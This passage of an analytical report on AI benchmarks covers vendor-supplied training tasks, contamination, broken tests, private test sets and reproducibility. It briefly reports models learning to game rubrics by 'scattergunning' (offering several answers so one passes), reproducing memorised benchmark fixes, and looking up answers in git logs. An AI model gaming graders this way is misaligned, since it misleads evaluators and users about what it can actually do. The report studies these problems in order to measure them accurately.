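where $G$ is the gain from general skill and $F$ is the gain from familiarity with that vendor's tasks and rubrics. Checking a payment schedule against the tax code belongs to $G$, because it would help with anyone's tax questions. Knowing how long an answer a vendor's rubrics tend to favour belongs to $F$. The equation assumes that the harness stays the same before and after training.

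Keeping benchmark tasks and worlds out of the training data does not make $F$ zero, because the training tasks still come from the same network of experts, who work with the same applications and write the same kind of rubric. Surge AI, another vendor, explains in its own study that a held-out set from the same source shares the features a model may have learned to exploit, so a model that has specialised too narrowly can keep scoring well on it.

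Mercor has found one such feature in its own benchmark. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls it scattergunning, which means offering several answers to a question that has only one. The original rubrics checked only that the right answer was present, so a model that gave three valuations of a company had three chances to pass. Mercor noticed this in July and removed or withheld the scores of models that did it. The September revision keeps 80 tasks per profession and adds details to the files so that each task has a single correct answer. Its new judging model gives no credit for hedged answers. Some older models' Pass@1 was more than 20% lower under this judge than under one that ignored hedging. The stricter judge also rejects more correct statements, 8.0% compared with 5.3% before.

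Reinforcement learning against the original kind of rubric would reward scattergunning, so a model could learn to do it without anyone intending that. AC-Small's final answers were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's. In February, Foody and colleagues judged the increase too moderate to suggest scattergunning. They added that many of GLM-4.7's answers were short only because it reported that it could not find the files. They may well be right, but length is weak evidence either way. All three rounds of training used the original benchmark. Mercor has posted the records of the September models' attempts online, so anyone could rescore those answers with a stricter judge.

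Tests from other makers help to separate $G$ from $F$ because they do not share the vendor's habits. If familiarity is worth almost nothing on an outside test, then

$$\Delta_{\text{outside}} \approx G'$$

where $G'$ is what the model's new general skills are worth on that test. A clear gain there shows that the model learned something general. It doesn't reveal the size of $G$, because a skill such as running code may matter more on one test than on another. A flat result is harder to read. The model may have learned nothing general, or the test may not call on what it learned.

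### What the April tests found

*Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, April 2026) examines whether AC-Small had only learned to do well on APEX-Agents. It compares AC-Small with GLM-4.7 on three other tests of practical work.

| Test | What the model has to do | Made by Mercor? | GLM-4.7 | AC-Small | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce finished work from 44 occupations | No (OpenAI) | 55.0% | 62.7% | 1 |
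| Toolathlon | Carry out jobs across 32 applications | No | 26.5% | 34.6% | 3 |
| APEX | Answer professional questions with the right files supplied and no tools | Yes | 52.5% | 58.2% | 8 |

The GDPval figures are the share of comparisons that the model's work wins or ties. Scores barely changed on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult academic questions, so training had not damaged the model's knowledge and probably hadn't added much to it. The gains seem to come from how the model approaches its work.

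Toolathlon is the best evidence of general skill because Mercor did not make it, Robinson ran it three times, and it tests software use, where AC-Small's attempts had changed most visibly. GDPval is closer to APEX-Agents in content, but Robinson ran it only once. In its September experiment, Mercor found that the score from a single pass over 480 tasks can vary by one to three points from run to run. Similar noise would probably not erase the 7.7-point gain on GDPval, but it makes the size of the gain uncertain.

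The APEX result is less useful for this purpose because Mercor made that test too. The largest gain by field was in medicine, although the training tasks covered only law, consulting and finance. The finance score fell slightly, within the margin of error. One would expect the opposite if the model had mainly learned facts about its training subjects.

Robinson attributes the gain in medicine to more thorough answers. In one diagnostic task, both models identified the right kinds of test, but GLM-4.7 left out details such as some of the veins to scan and the need for biopsies during a colonoscopy. AC-Small included them and got full marks. A doctor would want those details, but a model that has practised on Mercor's rubrics may also have learned that more detail earns more points. The medical result therefore suggests that the gain came from working habits rather than subject knowledge, but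 it doesn't establish whether AC-Small gained a general skill or became familiar with Mercor's grading.

These results make it likely that $G$ is above zero for AC-Small. They don't show how much of the gain $G$ accounts for, because a rise from 17th place to fourth can't be compared with 7.7 or 8 points. Mercor, which stands to profit from a good result, also chose the tests and reported the scores. There is no sign that it left out a bad result, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

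### Surge's transfer studies and Harvey's legal benchmark

Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on a collection of office tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It reports that pass@1 rose by 17.3 points on its own held-out tasks. Pass@1 also rose on three outside tests, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 points on τ²-Bench, where a model deals with simulated customers, and 3.5 points on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Surge did not use the outside tests to adjust the training or choose the final version of the model.

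If general skill adds the same number of points on every test, so that $G' = G$, the Toolathlon result puts familiarity's contribution to the gain on Surge's own tasks at $17.3 - 9.6 = 7.7$ points, or about 45% of the gain. The BFCL-V4 result puts it at 13.8 points, or about 80%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of outside test. The Toolathlon estimate may be too low, because Surge's training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". Surge says the collection contains none of the benchmark's tasks, but the name suggests a close resemblance. If the collection imitates the benchmark's style, some of the 9.6 points also reflect familiarity.

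An earlier Surge experiment gave similar results. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support organisation. The model's score on held-out tasks from the same environment rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, a gain of 11.4 points. Its largest gain on an outside benchmark was 7.4 points, on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which is also about customer service. Its score rose by 6.8 points on Toolathlon and by 4.5 on one part of BFCL.

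Outside gains thus seem to shrink as a test becomes less like the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) examines this more directly, using program-generated environments that let the researchers control how far each test departed from the training. On held-out tasks of the kinds used in training, the average gain was 0.56 on the paper's scale. On unfamiliar problems of a related kind it was 0.63, so small changes did not reduce the gain. When the researchers changed the structure of the decisions, or limited how far the model could probe its surroundings, the average gain fell to 0.24 in one group of tests and 0.16 in the other. Scores on an outside benchmark, BFCL V4, rose by 2.84 points across ten of its parts.

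A legal experiment from June tested a model only on other tasks from the benchmark used to train it. Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, publishes the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of more than 1,250 tasks across 24 practice areas. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes training GLM-5.1 on part of this benchmark and testing it on 180 held-out tasks. The share of rubric criteria the model met rose from 0.853 to 0.913, which put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 0.059 to 0.126, or from about 11 tasks to 23, so it still missed at least one criterion on roughly seven out of eight tasks.

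Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* breaks down part of the improvement. The model began to meet 243 criteria by giving exact figures instead of rounding them, 185 by always producing the required document, and 70 by no longer inventing facts that were not in the files. Exact figures and fewer invented facts would help any lawyer. Producing the document depends partly on knowing the harness. In one example, the untrained model wrote a faulty program to create a file instead of using the harness's tool, then looked for the result in the wrong folder. Learning to avoid those mistakes may not help in another law firm's software.

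The rise from 0.853 to 0.913 measures $G + F$ together, because the held-out tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks and neither company reports a score on a benchmark made by anyone else. Both companies conclude that the gains reflect "real legal competence", and they may be right about much of the rise.

### What an independent test would need

Outside researchers could already run part of a better test, since Mercor has released the weights of its September models and the untrained versions are public. They would need to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results and run both versions of each model several times in the same harness.

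They should also try a harness that the model has not seen in training. Mercor did this in September by moving the models to OpenCode, a coding harness with quite different tools. Most of the improvement on APEX-Agents remained, especially for the smaller model. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. These checks reduce the chance that the models had only learned Mercor's software, but they don't rule out problems with the rubrics, because the OpenCode test used the same 480 tasks and Terminal-Bench does not test law or banking.

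A reasonable estimate of $F$ would require a new set of professional tasks, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers hired by someone other than Mercor, with different applications and a different style of rubric. Because the work would be of the same kind, $G'$ should be close to $G$, and the difference between the two gains would provide the estimate. Experts could mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, to catch habits that score well with a judging model but would not satisfy a client.

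Two vendors' tasks would allow a still better design. Researchers would train one copy of a model on vendor A's tasks and another on vendor B's, then test both copies on both vendors' benchmarks. If $\Delta_{AB}$ is the gain on B's benchmark after training on A's tasks, the average advantage from familiarity is

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\Delta_{AA} - \Delta_{BA}) + (\Delta_{BB} - \Delta_{AB})\right]$$

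In an invented example, training on A's tasks adds 12 points on A's benchmark and 7 on B's, while training on B's tasks adds 6 on A's and 10 on B's. The copy trained on A's tasks scores 6 points higher than the other on A's benchmark, and the copy trained on B's tasks scores 3 points higher on B's. Familiarity therefore adds about 4.5 points, the average of the two advantages. If A's tasks are better teaching material in general, they raise $\Delta_{AA}$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ by similar amounts, which cancel out in that average.

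Cost is the main obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices of $200–2,000 a task, so two sets of 2,000 tasks would cost $800,000 to $8 million before any training. Few university groups can spend that much on one experiment. Vendors already own the tasks and could run the experiment together, but each would risk showing that models trained on its tasks mainly learn the tasks' format.

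### The vendors' reply

Vendors argue that the gains are real and that customers can use them. A firm that buys a model for checking company accounts wants one that opens the right files, runs a calculation instead of guessing, and finishes the document. In a library task described by Surge AI, the model had to compare four reports with a catalogue and write a list of changes. Before training, it gathered the right evidence but never wrote the list. After training, it wrote and checked the list, which is an improvement regardless of how it scores on other benchmarks.

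Familiarity can be valuable too. A new employee has to learn the firm's templates and its partners' preferences, and nobody regards this as cheating. If Harvey's rubrics describe what law firms want, a model that has learned them is more useful to law firms, even if part of the gain would disappear elsewhere. Training on a few thousand expert tasks may also give a business a cheaper model for work it does every day. Foody and colleagues point out that GLM-4.7 costs as little as $0.50 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs twenty times as much on long tasks.

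This is a good argument for a buyer whose work resembles the training tasks. It is less helpful to someone using a leaderboard to find the best model for law or finance in general. If one laboratory has trained on thousands of Mercor's tasks and another on none, only the first laboratory's score includes $F$, and the ranking partly reflects what each laboratory bought.

The leading score on the benchmark was 24.0% in January. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, on a page that also advertises expert-built training data. Better models probably explain most of the rise, and Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks in the September revision also raised scores overall. Without knowing which laboratories bought similar tasks, it is impossible to judge whether those purchases contributed.

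### What a model's documentation discloses

The natural place to look for this information would be a frontier model's documentation. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular fact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had tightened some of the others.

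Twelve of the indicators concern where training data comes from. Companies score on these by disclosing, for instance, their five largest sources of new human-made data and the instructions they gave the people who made it. The average score was 31%. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, and OpenAI 8%, or one indicator out of twelve. All three companies scored zero on the five indicators about the size and make-up of the data.

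Companies are much more willing to publish results. Twelve of the 13 reported how their models did on tests of ability, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Seven companies listed the abilities they had worked on in the later stages of training, where developers use most environments. Judging by the scores, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. A reader of these three companies' documentation could learn that a model did well at office work, but not whether the developer had trained it on office tasks from the company that made the test.

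A company could earn a perfect score on the Index without disclosing that information, because none of the 100 indicators explicitly mentions environments or graders. The closest are those on human-made and synthetic data. Wan and colleagues also generally give credit when a contract forbids a disclosure, if the company is clear about the obligation. A laboratory could therefore earn some points by explaining that its agreements with vendors are confidential. The Index covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so later documentation may be more or less informative than these scores suggest.

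IBM scored 95 out of 100, including full marks on data sources, so a commercial developer can disclose this information in detail. But IBM is not competing to train the most capable model, so it has less reason to hide its training priorities from rivals.

A more limited disclosure would still help people interpret scores. For each benchmark it reports, a developer could state whether the benchmark's maker also supplied training tasks, and roughly how many. This would reveal something about the developer's priorities but no task or rubric. Mercor has disclosed more than this about its September models. It reported the number of training tasks, the fields they cover and the company that made them, and it released the harness and the training program. Only the 1,928 tasks remain closed, so outsiders have to trust Mercor that none of them closely resembles a task in the benchmark.

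## What private tests protect and what they hide

Vendors keep training tasks secret mainly so they can sell them. Benchmark makers have another reason for secrecy, even if they sell nothing. A test measures ability only if the model hasn't seen the answers, and once anyone can download a task, a model can learn the answers.

### How a published task loses its value

Developers can spoil a public task by copying it into their training data or by training on tasks that closely resemble it. The model can also spoil it by looking up the answer during the test.

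Copying often happens by accident, because developers train on large collections of web pages and code that include popular benchmarks. Researchers have suspected this for years. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, 57% of the time, well above chance.

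More detailed evidence now exists for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 could see the original repair and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judging model rated how much specific knowledge each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself.

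All three models reproduced the original repair or exact task details for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, returned a repair to the web framework Django, including the line numbers. OpenAI did not report how often each model did this, so the experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material but not how much.

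There is also some evidence that this knowledge raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on this benchmark, and the best reported score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have remembered the same repairs, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the rise. But the effect could be large enough to matter, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule it out.

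A model can look up an answer it has not memorized. Coding tasks often come with the project's git log, a record of every change to the code. If the log runs past the date of the task, it contains the repair. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, reports that the model's developers altered the official setup of SWE-bench Pro so that models could not find answers there. The paper does not report how often a model had tried.

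Private tasks are safer in this respect because nobody has discussed them online. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web when attempting FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because most of the problems are unpublished and reading papers is a normal part of mathematics. But published work can still contain the answer to an unpublished problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

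Training on close variants is the hardest of the three to detect. Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for passages that overlap with the test, but this search misses reworded versions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on rephrased or translated test questions raises scores. In the paper's own experiments, a language model wrote new examples based on test questions. The researchers removed those too similar to the originals and trained two small models on the rest. Scores on the original test rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The experiments were about a security attack, and some of the gain may come from practice with the question format, but the results suggest that removing near-copies is a weak defence.

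Nobody has measured how much of this happens at the large developers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) repeats a common suspicion that developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-bench. Keeping a test private makes that harder, since a developer can't reword a task it has never seen. But the developer may still be able to buy similar tasks from the people who wrote the test, as Mercor's customers can.

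Keeping a test private also does little if its answers were already public. SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects, so the repairs were already on the internet. A task number includes the project's own number for the change, so Gemini may have learned its Django repair from Django's history rather than from the benchmark. Keeping SWE-bench private would have hidden which repairs it used, but the repairs would still have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore recommends tasks written privately by experts, as experts did for GDPval. For benchmarks that do go online, it suggests password protection and canary strings, unique marker texts that let developers find the files and remove them from training data.

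### Tasks that are dangerous to publish

For some biological and cybersecurity tasks, the risk that publishing them would help an attacker is a bigger worry than leakage. A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen needs correct answers to questions that are hard for a non-specialist. Those answers are the expertise a would-be attacker lacks, and a detailed rubric is close to a checklist. A cybersecurity task may contain a working attack on software that people still use.

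Publishing such tasks would also provide training material. Someone with an open-weight model could run reinforcement learning on a set of graded attack tasks, and the model would improve at the dangerous abilities the test was meant to detect.

The maker of an ordinary test can publish it after retiring it, but a pathogen task may be just as hazardous after every model has passed it. A software attack becomes less dangerous once users have installed the fix, and an exercise on invented software with planted weaknesses may reveal very little that an attacker could use. Hazard therefore justifies secrecy only for a limited group of tasks, which doesn't include benchmarks of spreadsheets or legal memos.

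Mistakes in tests of hazardous capabilities are unusually harmful, however. If a grader rejects correct answers, a dangerous model will look safer than it is. OpenAI notes more generally that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Only a small group is allowed to see the tasks, and it excludes most of the biologists and security researchers who might notice such a mistake.

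### How a test rejects a correct solution

SWE-bench shows how easily this can happen. It grades a model's repair with the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see.

The original programmer wrote those tests to check one particular repair. In one task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the model has to add type information to Pylint's diagrams. The original repair happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests begin by importing that function. The instruction doesn't include the name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check what its code does.

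Tests can also cover work that the instruction leaves out. A change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and the company kept 500. For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, as with Pylint. In 18.8%, they checked for work the task description didn't mention, as with SymPy. Another 5.1% had various other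 faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect many bad tests. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The overall share of faulty tasks could well be higher, because models pass tests that are too lenient, and tasks with such tests would rarely have been among the 138.

If the 82 tasks are close to impossible with the information given, a model with perfect skill and no prior knowledge would score about 84%. By February, the best reported score was 80.9%. Near that ceiling, gains depend increasingly on guessing or remembering details that the instructions omit, such as the name `get_annotation` or the parameter `edit_only`. A bad test can therefore make contamination worse, because a model that has seen the original repair is more likely to pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended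 SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro's public and closed parts

The data vendor Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro partly to prevent contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Where the code comes from | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks, tests and scores |
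| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing; Scale keeps it for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

The open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on these projects. The deterrent is only legal, though, and in February OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well. The cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

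The held-out tasks are secret but resemble the public ones, so if a model did much better on the public tasks, Scale would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained on them or on close variants. Scale could reveal such a gap without showing anyone a held-out task.

Deng and colleagues also tried to avoid the faults that had spoiled the earlier benchmark. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, the function names the tests expected. Engineers built the working copies of the code, and Scale ran the tests several times to remove any that gave inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

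Such faults were still common. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, from which it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then examined each flagged task in its own code repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis, and identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

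Many of the faults were familiar ones, with tests that enforced unstated details and instructions that left out requirements. Some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so the other 445 may contain more faults.

Another reason to be careful with these numbers is that the best models had by then reached 80.3% on the public tasks, more than they could get from sound tasks alone. The agents considered the tests too lenient in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score only 75–77%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have passed at least 26–37 tasks that OpenAI considered unfair in some other way. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered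 them. Alternatively, the reviewers may have been too severe, and some of those tasks may have been fair.

OpenAI has an interest in declaring tasks broken, because doing so excuses the models that fail them. When the tasks are public, readers can check the claim themselves. Anyone can open the Pylint task and see that the tests import a function that isn't named in the instruction. Scale can dispute individual cases, and other developers can rescore their models without the tasks they consider unfair. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it.

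Nobody outside Scale can do the same for the other 1,134 tasks. An auditor would need the instructions, the tests, the original repairs, a working copy of each codebase and preferably some models' attempts. Scale made all three parts by the same process, so about 30% of the closed tasks, or roughly 340, could plausibly be broken too. The startups could check the tasks made from their own code, but they have little reason to. A laboratory that sees only its model's total score can't tell whether the model failed tasks because they were hard or because they were broken.

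This makes the commercial scores difficult to interpret. In Deng and colleagues' results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of business code, which is plausible. But the models may also have been trained on some of the public code, or more of the commercial tasks may be broken. A company that wants to know how well a model would handle its own code needs to know which explanation is right, and only Scale has the material to find out. Unless Scale lets an outside auditor inspect at least a sample, readers have to accept its explanation or ignore the scores.

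### FrontierMath and the funder with access

FrontierMath does not rely on public source material, because mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has published only 12 of them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The score impressed people partly because they believed no AI company had seen the problems.

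OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that several mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about the funding or the access.

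Epoch AI explained that a benchmark of this size was expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. It also promised to tell contributors more clearly in future who was paying and who would see their work. Elliot Glazer, the institute's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as adding that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on a holdout set. Epoch was still developing that set, the main safeguard, when the score became public.

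Epoch now states what OpenAI can see. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, OpenAI had access to all 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers and to the solutions of 237. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, with their solutions. In the easier tiers, OpenAI lacked only 53 solutions, which a company could hire mathematicians to work out. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are a cleaner test because OpenAI has not seen them.

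A model that had trained on the problems its developer could access should do better on those than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems in the easier tiers and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, however, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The small holdouts limit what this comparison can reveal. The standard error of the difference between two pass rates is

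$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}+\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_h$ are the pass rates on accessible and held-out problems, and $n_a$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of problems. For the easier tiers, with 237 and 53 problems, it is about 7.5 points. The observed gap of 10 points therefore has a 95% range of roughly −5 to +25. The result is compatible with no advantage at all, and also with a large one. The Tier 4 result is mildly reassuring, but it rests on only 48 problems.

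Exclusive access also raises a question of fairness. Every developer can see SWE-bench Verified, so all have the same chance to misuse it. With FrontierMath, OpenAI could study most of the problems while its rivals saw only the published samples. Even without training on the problems, a company could use them to choose between training methods, as Mercor did openly with its own benchmark. But OpenAI had lost first place by June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

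### Who found the errors in FrontierMath

Those June scores come from a corrected version. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and began a thorough human review. It released the new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

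Epoch therefore found the errors itself, using AI systems to flag possible errors and people to confirm them. Earlier checks had missed most of them. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews found that about one in 20 problems needed correction. The 2026 review found errors at about eight times that rate, although it may also have counted smaller faults.

A wrong reference answer, like an overly strict software test, can give a correct answer a score of zero. Epoch AI reports that the corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models similar, which suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The old scores understated how much mathematics AI could do, but they did not badly mislead people who used them to compare models.

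The size of the effect is less certain. Digital Applied compares scores from different sources and finds that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, or from about 17 of the 48 unpublished problems in the old version to about 30 of the 41 in the new one. That is 13 more solved problems, but Epoch corrected only 12 in this tier. Corrections and removals could explain nearly all of the jump only if the model failed all 12 before and solved them all afterwards. Variation between runs or a change in settings probably contributed.

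Very few people could have found the errors earlier. Contributors knew their own problems, and OpenAI had most of the solutions. If OpenAI noticed that some of its models' correct answers were scoring zero, it has not said so publicly. Other mathematicians could examine only a few published samples, and they still can't check whether the 135 corrected problems are now right.

### Leakage and error-finding

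These three benchmarks only partly fit the pattern of outsiders correcting public tests while errors persist in private ones.

| Benchmark | Who could see the tasks | Who reported the faults | Time after release | Share of tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | OpenAI, which made it | 18 months | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Anyone | OpenAI, which did not make it | 10 months | About 30% |
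| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, contributors and, for most problems, OpenAI | Epoch AI, which made it | 19 months | 42% |

Only the audit of SWE-bench Pro came from an outsider, and that outsider was one of the richest AI companies. Publication allows others to find errors but doesn't fund the search. Thousands of people could have read the Pylint test in 2024, but a systematic audit took several engineers per task, and few of the people who quote a benchmark score have the time or money for that.

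AI systems have since made it much easier to check tests for problems. Both of the later audits began by having models search for suspicious tasks, and OpenAI says that models can now find problems that were previously too costly or impractical to detect at scale. Owners now have less excuse for never having checked a private test thoroughly, and outsiders could check many more public tests than before.

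An owner may still prefer not to look for errors. Corrections are embarrassing, make old scores obsolete, and may annoy customers who have advertised those scores. Epoch published a figure that reflected badly on its own work, which is a good reason to trust it. But when an owner reports no errors, outsiders can't tell whether it looked for any. Wohnig and colleagues argue that private benchmarks move authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. Users of FrontierMath depended on Epoch's care in this way, and for a year and a half they couldn't know that the reference answers were often wrong.

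The case for secrecy is strongest when a test already has good answers and many developers want to do well on it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for organisations outside the frontier laboratories to run held-out tests with strict access controls. This would address the conflict of interest at FrontierMath better than a verbal promise did, but someone would still have to check the questions.

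It is harder to say how much longer a test stays useful if it is kept secret. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and the best model was solving nearly nine tenths of the private FrontierMath after 19 months. Models had become better at mathematics, which secrecy can't prevent. If a test will be too easy in two years anyway, publishing it does less harm than its owner may fear. But leakage can distort scores long before a test becomes too easy, and during that time a private test gives more believable evidence of whether a model can solve something new.

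One compromise is to publish tasks once models can solve them, when secrecy protects little. Readers could then see what a high score means, and mathematicians could look for mistakes. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* wanted Epoch to do this but assumed that its exclusive deal with OpenAI ruled it out. If so, the problems stayed private partly because of who owned them, which is a commercial rather than a scientific reason.

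Epoch AI has also tried a test that needs no secrecy because nobody knows the answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 unsolved problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. If a problem is stated correctly, a proof that passes the check solves it. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean. Epoch had AI translate the other 18 and warns that those translations may contain errors. Because the statements are public, any Lean expert can check them for mistakes.

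The problems still become less useful as tests once they are solved, because later models can learn the solutions. Seventeen had been solved by late October 2026. Epoch AI lists every solution, including those by people, and compares its date with the end of the models' training data. As of late October, the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first solution appeared. A full run costs up to $300 and takes up to 72 hours for each problem, or about $20,000 per model. The approach also works only where a computer can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. A computer can't check whether a memo about payments to shareholders is sound, so somebody has to write the reference answer to that task and decide who may see it.

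## Who can run the tests and repeat the results

Readers who can't see a benchmark's reference answers could still check a score by rerunning the test if they had the tasks, the grader, the harness, access to the same model, and enough money for the run. Outside groups usually lack at least one of these.

### What a repeat run requires

The owner of a private test withholds the tasks and the grader, so outsiders can't run FrontierMath or the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro themselves. Most of the developers that Wan and colleagues scored also withheld the code and prompts behind their results. The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can change or withdraw the version it tested.

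The version of a model that was scored may also differ from the one people can use. This happened in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the organisers as saying that the listed model was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the votes and said they would also test the downloadable version.

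Repeating a score is hard even when nothing is secret. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 simple benchmarks from HELM, an open test suite, and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. On WikiFact, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers. On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. On a third test, the same procedure selected different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Batzner and colleagues could trace most of these differences because HELM had published its individual answers.

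### How much the harness can change

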